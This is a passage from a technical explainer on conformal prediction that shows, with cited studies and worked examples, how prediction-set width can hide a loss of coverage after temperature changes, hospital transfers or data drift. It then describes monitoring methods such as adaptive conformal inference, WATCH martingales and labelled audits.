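1. A top label never scores above 0, and any other label never scores below 0.
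2. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n top-label scores, so it is at most 0. Unless scores tie, only the top label can enter a set.
3. By the usual rank argument, the top label of a new input enters with probability k/(n+1).

The expected width is therefore k/(n+1), or about 0.80 for an 80% target, no matter how often the top labels are wrong. In the experiment, the average width stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 in all nine conditions in the table above, while coverage ranged from 26% to 78%.

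The same thing happens with the NLL whenever the pseudo-calibrated cut-off is above 0.5, because two labels can't both have probabilities above 0.5. Recalibrating on a model's own answers therefore removes any information that set width contained about the shift. Ordinary calibration doesn't have this problem, because its scores come from true outputs.

A modified version restores some of the lost information by replacing the top label with a random one wherever the model's entropy is high. This raises the threshold when many inputs are uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the average width rose from 1.46 to 4.84 as the noise increased, and coverage stayed at 78% or more. Because the method relies on entropy to detect uncertainty, it gives little protection against confident errors.

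### Changing a language model's settings

A threshold can also stop matching a model when the data stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested language models that were calibrated under one configuration and run under another. They used eight small open models, four benchmarks with fixed lists of answers, and 12 configurations, each combining one of three weight formats (16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit) with one of four temperatures (0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0).

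Temperature controls how sharply a model concentrates its probability. The model divides its logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities, by the temperature T. For a choice among single tokens, this is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Here is its effect on three answers with a fixed cut-off of 0.25:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Width |
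|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 1 |

Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so the top answer is right equally often at every temperature. But a user who calibrates at 2.0 and then runs the model at 0.5 gets a prediction set with one answer instead of three.

Doula and Mühlhäuser scored answers by one minus their probability, which gives the same sets as the NLL of the probabilities over the listed answers. In the main experiment, they ran every model in the 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. They compared a threshold from the same configuration with thresholds from the other 11. These are averages over the eight models:

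| Benchmark | Coverage, same configuration | Coverage, average of the others | Coverage, worst | Width, same configuration | Width, average of the others | Width, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 7.11 | 4.01 | 2.61 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 2.04 | 1.44 | 1.21 |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 1.61 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

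Coverage and width both fell most on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because every column in the table applies a different threshold to the same model outputs. Lowering a threshold can only remove answers, so width and coverage have to fall together.

A user monitoring the model would compare the width before and after the configuration changed. When each 4-bit configuration had its own threshold, the average width on MMLU-Pro over the four temperatures was also 7.11. Someone who calibrated at a higher temperature and then switched to 0.5 would therefore typically see the average set shrink from about seven answers to four while coverage dropped from about 90% to 64%, so an alarm for rising width would not go off.

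Raising the temperature can have the opposite effect, making sets wider than usual while coverage stays on target. On MMLU-Pro, the published averages imply that the 4-bit models, run at temperatures of 1.0 to 2.0 with thresholds from other configurations, had coverage of about 91% and an average width of 7.6.

DBPedia-14, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, shows that the same change in temperature can move width in opposite directions for different models. Again, the models run in the 4-bit format, and the figures for the higher temperatures follow from the published averages:

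| Model | Threshold and running temperature | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Same configuration | 90% | 3.51 |
| | Other configurations, run at 0.5 | 80% | 2.25 |
| | Other configurations, run at 1.0 to 2.0 | 94% | 8.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same configuration | 90% | 0.91 |
| | Other configurations, run at 0.5 | 95% | 0.97 |
| | Other configurations, run at 1.0 to 2.0 | 44% | 0.45 |

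Gemma-2-2B needed several labels to reach 90% coverage, so its probability cut-off was low, and more labels passed it when higher temperatures flattened the distribution. Its sets more than doubled in width while coverage rose, so the widening was a false alarm. Qwen2.5-7B was right more than 90% of the time, so its cut-off was high, and even its top labels fell below it when the distribution flattened. On average, at least 55% of its sets were empty at the higher temperatures. The average width was barely larger than the coverage, so the non-empty sets nearly always contained the correct label. The cut-off no longer suited the flatter distribution, but the model's answers may have been nearly as good as before.

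A similar calculation shows why a high cut-off behaves this way. Suppose a model gives one of 14 labels a probability of 0.90 and divides the rest equally. Doubling the temperature reduces the top label's probability to about 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.70, the set goes from containing only the correct label to being empty.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either the temperature or the numerical format is enough to cause a loss of coverage. Their averages support this more clearly for temperature than for format. When they fix the running temperature at 0.5 to isolate the effect of format, nine of the 11 other calibration configurations still differ in temperature, so the averages mix the two effects. They also note that they have no theory to predict which changes will cause undercoverage.

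One of their remedies is to calibrate under every configuration and use the largest threshold. This guarantees coverage under each configuration, because the resulting set always contains the set that the configuration's own threshold would give. But it makes sets wider whenever that threshold is lower. Averaged over the four temperatures, the sets on MMLU-Pro held 8.9 answers, compared with 7.1 when each configuration had its own threshold. Recalibrating after a change gives smaller sets, but someone using a hosted model may not learn that it has changed.

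### Moving a model to another hospital

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease in data from a hospital in Vellore, India. The threshold for 90% coverage came from 60 patients there. Eniolade then tested the classifiers on 61 more patients from the same hospital and on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The score was again equivalent to the NLL:

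| Classifier | Coverage, India | Width, India | Coverage, Boston | Width, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 1.07 | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 0.97 | 20.6% | 0.80 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 96.7% | 0.97 | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Support-vector machine | 91.8% | 0.92 | 21.6% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 1.00 | 24.7% | 0.99 |

Coverage fell sharply for all five models, but their sets did not widen noticeably. With logistic regression, every patient in Boston got a set containing exactly one diagnosis, and more than three quarters of those diagnoses were wrong. Naive Bayes behaved almost identically. Its average set width changed by 0.01, too little for a monitoring system to detect, while coverage fell by 74 percentage points.

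XGBoost's average width instead halved, because 53% of its sets were empty. A user would have had to watch for decreases in width, not only increases, to notice this.

Logistic regression's 23.7% coverage equals the share of Boston patients who had kidney disease, which is the coverage a classifier would get if it confidently diagnosed the disease in everyone. A model trained on the Indian data, where 62.5% of patients had the disease, might lean towards that diagnosis, but this alone wouldn't produce such a complete failure.

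The study is better evidence that set width can fail to reveal an unreliable model than of how such models usually perform in a new hospital. Seven of the 24 features were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The classifiers ranked the Boston patients at best slightly better than chance. This is surprising because Eniolade calculated the Boston diagnoses from blood creatinine, which was also one of the classifiers' inputs. Part of the failure may therefore come from differences in how measurements were recorded in the two datasets. Such errors also happen in real deployments, and set width would not have revealed this one in at least three of the five classifiers.

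Coverage can also fail when a hospital sees the same kinds of cases in different proportions. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics. With APS, coverage met its target on new images from those clinics but not on images from two others. It also failed when they resampled the original clinics' test images to change the proportion of tumours. Calibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage there.

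They report coverage but not width for these shifts. The earlier example with two overlapping classes shows that width can stay the same when class proportions change. Every set in that example held one label, and the sets covered 99% of the common class and 32% of the rare one. If the rare class grows from 5% to 50% of cases, coverage falls from 96% to about 66%, while the average width stays at exactly 1.

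### Supply chains during COVID-19

Lee's case study covers eight prediction tasks in a company's supply chain, such as choosing the payment terms or shipping point for an order. The models were LightGBM classifiers, which add decision trees one after another, trained on orders placed before February 2020. The threshold for 90% coverage was set using orders from February to July 2020, and the test orders came later. With a similar split of data from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most two percentage points, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the coverage losses below.

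For seven of the tasks, Lee also measured how the entropy of the model's probabilities changed between the two later periods:

| Task | Coverage before | Coverage after | Change in entropy (nats) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | −1.98 | +4.0 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | −0.75 | +11.9 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | −1.27 | +1.0 |
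| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | +0.47 | +13.1 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | +0.18 | −8.7 |
| Delivery terms | 95.5% | 87.0% | +0.36 | +7.6 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.03 | −0.2 |

Entropy rose in the three tasks with moderate losses, as expected if width is a useful warning sign, but it fell in the three tasks where coverage collapsed. A user monitoring uncertainty would therefore have been reassured about the severe failures.

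Lee attributes the severe failures to models relying on a single feature whose values changed. For shipping condition and sales group, that feature was the sales document number. Only 2% of the numbers from the training and test periods combined appeared in both, so the models were confidently extrapolating. Across the eight tasks, the top feature's share of a model's feature importance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and a neural network (0.43), and was not statistically significant for either.

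The conclusion that these models became "confidently wrong" and their sets shrank calls for some caution. The evidence for narrower sets is a fall in entropy, not measured widths. Accuracy also rose in all three tasks with severe losses, which is odd if the models' confident answers were mostly wrong.

The score may explain this. Lee used the version of APS that counts a label's own probability in full. If the threshold is 0.95 and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, that label scores 0.98 and is excluded, which leaves the set empty. In the shipping condition task, the average score of the true label rose from 0.54 to 0.98. A true label can score that high either because the model is almost sure of it or because it ranks below labels that hold nearly all the probability. Lee's explanation assumes the second case, but the rising accuracy suggests that confident correct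 answers caused some of the loss.

Under either explanation, greater confidence makes the sets narrower, so an alarm triggered by wider sets would have failed. But the losses may differ in size with NLL scores, because confidence in a correct label can't exclude that label from an NLL set.

### Which changes move width which way

All six combinations of width and coverage occur, some in experiments and some in the worked examples:

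| Average width | Coverage held or rose | Coverage fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Higher temperature (Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14) | Noise (CIFAR-100); a larger share of hard inputs |
| Roughly flat | Changes of configuration on MobileActions | New hospital (logistic regression, naive Bayes); different class proportions; new correct answers for the same inputs |
| Fell | A larger share of easy inputs | Lower temperature (MMLU-Pro); noise (MNIST); new hospital (XGBoost); higher temperature (Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14) |

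The top right cell contains the only cases in which wider sets correctly signal lost coverage. These cases require a cut-off low enough to admit outputs other than the top one. The model must also become less confident as its task gets harder. A correct model does this by definition when the mix of inputs changes, and a real model may do it under moderate noise. Even then, the change in width can badly understate the loss of coverage, as it did on CIFAR-100.

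Width and coverage can both fall whether the model becomes more or less confident. If it becomes more confident, less likely outputs fall below the probability cut-off and the remaining sets look precise. If it becomes less confident and the cut-off is high, even the most likely outputs can fall below it, leaving empty sets. Empty sets are easier to detect because the user can count them without labels, whereas narrow sets caused by misplaced confidence look the same as those from a model that has improved.

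The result depends on the model as well as the type of shift. Lee repeated the supply-chain tests with CatBoost, another method that builds decision trees one after another, though with only one training run per task. On the shipping condition task, coverage fell by 72 percentage points with LightGBM and by one point with CatBoost. On the shipping point task, it fell by 19 points with LightGBM and by 62 with CatBoost.

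## How can set width be monitored so that a change is informative?

Set width can respond to the true outputs only if the threshold is rolling rather than frozen, because a rolling threshold depends on how the model scores recent labelled cases.

The overconfident model in the three-answer example gives its answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, but its top answer is right only half the time. If each of the other two is right a quarter of the time, the true answer scores 0.05 nats in half of all cases, 3.51 in a quarter and 3.91 in a quarter. Covering 90% of true answers then takes a threshold of 3.91 nats instead of 2.30, and the set grows from one answer to three. Width reflects the model's errors only after someone has observed them.

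### What width adds once labels are available

Anyone with fresh labels can also measure coverage and average NLL directly, so recalibrated width is worth tracking only if it adds something to them. Here are all the measures for the four situations in that example:

| Situation | Coverage, frozen threshold | Average NLL | Width, frozen threshold | New threshold (nats) | Width, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
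| No change | 95% | 0.52 | 2 | 2.30 | 2 |
| Overconfident model | 50% | 1.88 | 1 | 3.91 | 3 |
| Uncertain, accurate probabilities | 100% | 1.08 | 3 | 1.39 | 3 |
| Underconfident model | 100% | 0.93 | 3 | 0.92 | 1 |

Recalibrated width distinguishes the underconfident model, whose top answer is nearly always right, from the uncertain one, even though both have 100% coverage and similar average NLLs. But it is the same for the overconfident and uncertain models, which coverage and NLL clearly separate. Its main use is to express degraded performance in practical terms, as the number of answers a user must now accept to get 90% coverage.

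Set width is also slow to react. Suppose the user calibrates on the latest 1,000 labelled cases and the model becomes overconfident overnight. The sets contain one answer until about 200 new cases have entered the window, then grow to two, and reach three after about 400. With the old threshold, the sets would have missed the correct answer in about ten of the first 20 new cases, compared with the usual one, so someone counting misses would have noticed almost at once. A shorter window reacts sooner but makes the threshold noisier.

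Rolling thresholds also make the problem harder to notice, because once the threshold has adapted, coverage returns to near 90% and only the set width is still affected. The user should therefore also keep comparing the scores of new labels with the original threshold.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of recalculating a threshold from a window, the user can adjust the error level after every case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from the target level α and update the working level αₜ by

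αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the latest set missed the true output and 0 if it didn't. The threshold for the next case is the 1−αₜ₊₁ quantile of the calibration scores. A miss lowers the working level and widens later sets, while a hit narrows them slightly.

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. Starting from 0.1, eleven consecutive misses bring the level to 0.001, and a twelfth makes it negative. The threshold is then infinite and the set is the whole output space. It stays that way for eight cases, because each counts as a hit and raises the level by only 0.001.

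The shortest possible delay is twelve cases, but the overconfident model misses only half the time, so the level falls by 0.004 per case on average and takes about 25 cases to reach zero. If the calibration scores still come from before the change, the highest is 3.00 nats, which is too low to admit a second answer. The method then alternates between sets with only the top answer and sets with all three. To average 90% coverage, it must return all three about 80% of the time, and recent misses, not the inputs themselves, determine when it does so. Gibbs and Candès advise re-estimating the quantiles from recent data, which would include the new scores of 3.51 and 3.91.

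A larger step shortens the delay but makes width less stable. With a step of 0.01, αₜ still varies by chance, mostly between 0.06 and 0.14, even if nothing has changed and the calibration quantiles are accurate. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the interval's width would then vary between about 3.8 and 3.0. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005, which reduces this variation by about 30%, but αₜ then becomes negative only after 23 consecutive misses.

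Their guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting level. For the values in the example, this is 91/T. After 1,000 cases, the guarantee allows a miss rate as high as 19%, and after 10,000 it allows about 11%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream.

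Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that sets can meet this kind of guarantee without using any information about the data. A rule that returns every possible output nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage. They instead add up how far the probability of coverage, given the past data, is from the target at each step. Their method checks for drift in the scores and updates the calibration set when it detects any. They prove that the method's total is close to the smallest any method can guarantee when cases are independent and their distribution changes abruptly or gradually.

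Adaptation can work well when labels arrive quickly. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed level, coverage clearly failed for four of them, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method performed well for all 12. The choice of score still affected coverage, which swung much more widely when they stopped dividing errors by the predicted volatility, even with adaptation. They leave delayed labels as an open problem, and delays are common where labelling requires a medical diagnosis or an expert review.

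For monitoring, the working level contains no information beyond a count of misses. Adding up the updates gives

αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(αt − number of misses so far),

so a user who knows the number of misses can calculate the level exactly. A rise in width under this method may mean that the inputs have changed, that the sets have recently missed more often, or both. Logging αₜ next to width separates the two.

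### Betting against the assumption of no change

A running count of misses uses only whether each true output was in its set. A conformal test martingale uses the rank of each true output's score, so it can also respond to changes that haven't yet caused many misses.

Each new labelled case gets a conformal p-value, roughly the share of earlier scores at least as high as its own. If the cases are exchangeable, and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The method then tracks the wealth of an imaginary bettor who bets that they aren't. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth after each p-value p by

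1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and the bettor chooses it before seeing p. Setting ε to −1 pays when p is small, which means the true output fitted the model unusually badly. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 times the starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring continues.

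Suppose that after a change all p-values fall evenly between 0 and 0.5. A bettor who always sets ε to −1 multiplies their wealth by about 1.24 per case in the long run and reaches 100 times the starting value after about 21 cases. In practice, a bettor takes longer because they have to learn which way to bet.

This betting rule would miss the failure in the three-answer example. Half the new true answers score 0.05 nats, lower than every old score, and get p-values near 1. The other half score at least 3.51 nats, higher than every old score, and get p-values near 0. The average is still about 0.5, so the bettor's wealth does not tend to grow, even though coverage under the old threshold has fallen from 95% to 50%. A bet that pays for p-values at both extremes would detect the failure, and so would counting misses.

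### How WATCH separates two kinds of change

An ordinary test martingale raises an alarm for any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. WATCH tries to ignore changes in the inputs that it can correct for. It runs two martingales in parallel:

1. One looks only at the inputs and measures how far each new input is from earlier ones. It needs no labels.
2. The main one uses the scores of true outputs. At first it treats all calibration cases equally.
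3. When the input martingale passes a set level, WATCH starts to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. It gives the corresponding calibration cases more weight, both in the p-values and in the prediction sets.
4. If the main martingale still raises an alarm, reweighting hasn't explained the change.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Quiet | The inputs changed, and reweighting corrected for it |
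| Rises | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for reweighting |
| Quiet | Alarm | The relation between inputs and outputs changed |

When both martingales rise, the relation between inputs and outputs may have changed too. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are right, so a poor estimate may cause an alarm. Prinster and colleagues corrected their general theorem, which lacked a necessary assumption in earlier published versions, and report that the correction doesn't affect WATCH's experiments.

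In a test of WATCH on medical-spending data, the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 test cases, in a way that made spending easier to predict. Coverage with ordinary intervals rose above its 90% target, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage on target and raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm under mild and moderate changes but did under the most severe one. This result is an average of only five runs.

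They also changed the relation between inputs and outputs and counted how many cases each method needed to detect it. The comparison methods, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, track the miss rate directly. The first two columns of results use alarms with at most a 1% chance of ever being false, and the last two use alarms designed to average about 20,000 cases between false ones:

| Data | WATCH, 1% ever | Miss rate, 1% ever | WATCH, periodic | Miss rate, periodic |
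|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Prinster and colleagues conclude that WATCH detects changes faster than tracking the miss rate does. With the strict false-alarm limit, it was three to five times as fast. With periodic alarms, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, and no faster on the bike rental data. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so reweighting avoids needless alarms but doesn't speed up detection. All these delays assume that each label arrives before the next case.

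### What unlabelled data can prove

Labels are expensive, but Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that no statistic computed without labels can replace them if the data may change arbitrarily. Their theorem applies to rules that must cover every class at the target rate, and the proof compares two scenarios that look the same without labels.

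Suppose half of all inputs fall in region A and half in region B, and every input in B belongs to class c. In the first case, every input in A belongs to class d. In the second, half the inputs in A belong to c and half to d, with no visible difference between them. The inputs are distributed identically in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, and a rule chosen using only unlabelled data must behave the same way in both. To cover 90% of class c in the second case, the rule must include c for at least 70% of the inputs in A. In the first case, those inclusions widen the sets without improving coverage.

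The same reasoning applies to a single threshold in the three-answer example. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95, the 90% threshold is 0.05 nats when that answer is right 95% of the time and 3.91 nats when it is right 50% of the time, but the unlabelled record is the same in both cases.

Label-free methods can still work if something limits how the data can change. For example, the relation between inputs and outputs may stay fixed while the inputs change, as WATCH's reweighting assumes. But that assumption needs its own evidence. Han and colleagues trained an action-recognition model on one collection of recordings and tested it on another made with different sensors. Coverage fell to about 50% against a 90% target, and the sets contained 0.72 labels on average.

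Users can prove a loss of coverage without labels when too many sets are empty. If 15% of sets are empty, for example, coverage is at most 85%. In Boston, 53% of the kidney-disease classifier's sets were empty, so this check could have detected the loss before anyone there had a diagnosis. The check can never show that coverage is adequate, and it stops working if the user adds the top answer to every empty set.

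Width can also help estimate quantities other than coverage once the miss rate is known. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction sets on unlabelled cases to bound an average. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its invoices customers will pay late. Its sets contain only "late" for 20% of invoices, both outcomes for 10%, and only "on time" for the rest. If every set were correct, the share would lie between 20% and 30%. With a miss rate of 10%, it lies between 10% and 40%, and with a miss rate of 30%, between 0% and 60%. The range depends on the miss rate even though the sets are equally wide in all three cases.

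### What a few labels can do

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a small audit model on some of the labels from the new population to predict whether the original classifier's top label is right. They use the other labels to set the threshold.

When there are two possible labels, the audit model's estimate replaces the classifier's probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.95, but the audit model estimates that the classifier is right only 55% of the time on similar images. The method then scores "tumour" and "no tumour" as if their probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, which makes a set containing both labels more likely. Overall coverage holds even if the audit model is poor, because the threshold comes from separate labelled cases from the same population.

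Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images, 90% from the hospital where the classifier was trained and 10% from another. They used 200 to 2,000 labels. Ordinary conformal sets, calibrated on the same mixed population, reached 90% coverage overall but covered too few of the images on which the classifier was least reliable. The audited sets covered more of those images with a similar average size. Retraining the classifier on the new labels produced larger sets that distinguished poorly between reliable and unreliable cases.

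This makes width a better guide to the model's actual errors, but only where the audit model can predict which inputs cause them. If the overconfident model in the three-answer example failed at random, the audit model's best estimate would be 50% for every input, and all the sets would widen. Zhou and colleagues also say the method is weak when the labelled sample is very small, and they haven't yet extended it to continuous streams of data.

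Guaranteeing coverage for each class requires far more labels. Han and colleagues propose an audit that sets a threshold for each class so that, with 95% confidence, every class is covered at the target rate. For 60 types of action and a 90% target, each class needs at least 74 labels before its threshold can be finite, or 4,440 labels overall. With 79 labels per class, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as sets from ordinary class thresholds based on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large.

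*The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (Ali, Cauchois and Duchi, 2021) gives a method that suits cases where the aim is only to find groups on which the model has got worse. It combines the conformal p-values within each group and limits the expected share of false discoveries. It also works with partial labels, such as a purchase that shows which product a customer chose but not how they would rank the others. The combined value is twice the group's average p-value. This rule is cautious because a group reaches the 5% level on its own only if its average p-value is 0.025 or less, which requires nearly all its true outputs to fit unusually badly. Counting misses in each group is more sensitive to a moderate fall in coverage.

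### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels depends on the fall in coverage the user wants to detect. For a one-sided test at level 5% with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the chosen size, the usual normal approximation gives

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀−p₁)]²,

where p₀ is normal coverage and p₁ the reduced coverage. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is

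[(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69.

| Coverage falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 20 |
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 253 |
| 88% | 1,471 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic. With 69 cases and 90% coverage, we expect about seven misses. An exact test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 12 or more misses, and it detects a fall in coverage to 80% about 75% of the time.

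These numbers are small compared with the cost of running most deployed models, but they grow if groups are checked separately. Five groups need 69 labels each, or 345 in all. Twelve independent monthly audits at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a long-running system needs a stricter level or a test designed for continuous monitoring. The labelled cases must also be a random sample of live inputs, because cases reviewed after a customer complaint will make coverage look worse than it is.

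A threshold's true coverage can differ from its target, so a large labelled test before deployment gives a better baseline value for p₀ than the nominal 90%.

### A monitoring procedure

1. Fix the model version, numerical format, temperature, prompt and method of generating candidates. Calibrate under exactly these settings, and treat any change to them as a new deployment.
2. Save a few hundred inputs and run them again on a schedule. If their widths change under the same threshold, the model or its settings have changed, possibly without notice from the provider. If only the widths for live inputs change, the inputs have changed. Sets built from sampled answers vary between runs, so measure that variation first.
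3. Log how many sets have each width, not just the average. An average of 1 can come from sets with one answer each or from an even mix of empty sets and sets with two. Count empty sets and abstentions separately, before any repair.
4. Label a random sample of live cases at regular intervals, whether or not width has changed. Record coverage under the original threshold, the average NLL and how often the top answer is right. For text, also record how often the candidate pool contains an acceptable answer.
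5. Bring the next audit forward if the widths change sharply or the share of empty sets rises above α.
6. If coverage has fallen, recalibrate on fresh labels and record the new width. Keep the original threshold running for comparison.

The user can then read the change in width together with the result of the audit:

| Widths under the original threshold | Audited coverage | Likely causes | Next step |
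|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | Held or rose | More ambiguous inputs, or a less confident model | Check the top answer's accuracy, and recalibrate if it has held |
| Wider | Fell | Harder inputs that the model partly recognises | Recalibrate, then decide whether the wider sets are still useful |
| Unchanged | Fell | New correct outputs for the same inputs, or confident errors | Recalibrate, and retrain if the new sets are too wide |
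| Narrower, with many empty sets | Fell | A less confident model with a high cut-off | Check the settings and the top answer's accuracy |
| Narrower, with few empty sets | Fell | Misplaced confidence | Stop relying on narrow sets until recalibration |
| Narrower | Held or rose | Easier inputs or a better model | Continue the scheduled audits |

An audit may include enough cases to detect a problem but too few to recalibrate the threshold accurately. Recalibrating on 69 cases gives a threshold whose true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. After an alarm, the user may therefore need several hundred more labels before the new width reliably measures how much the model has deteriorated.
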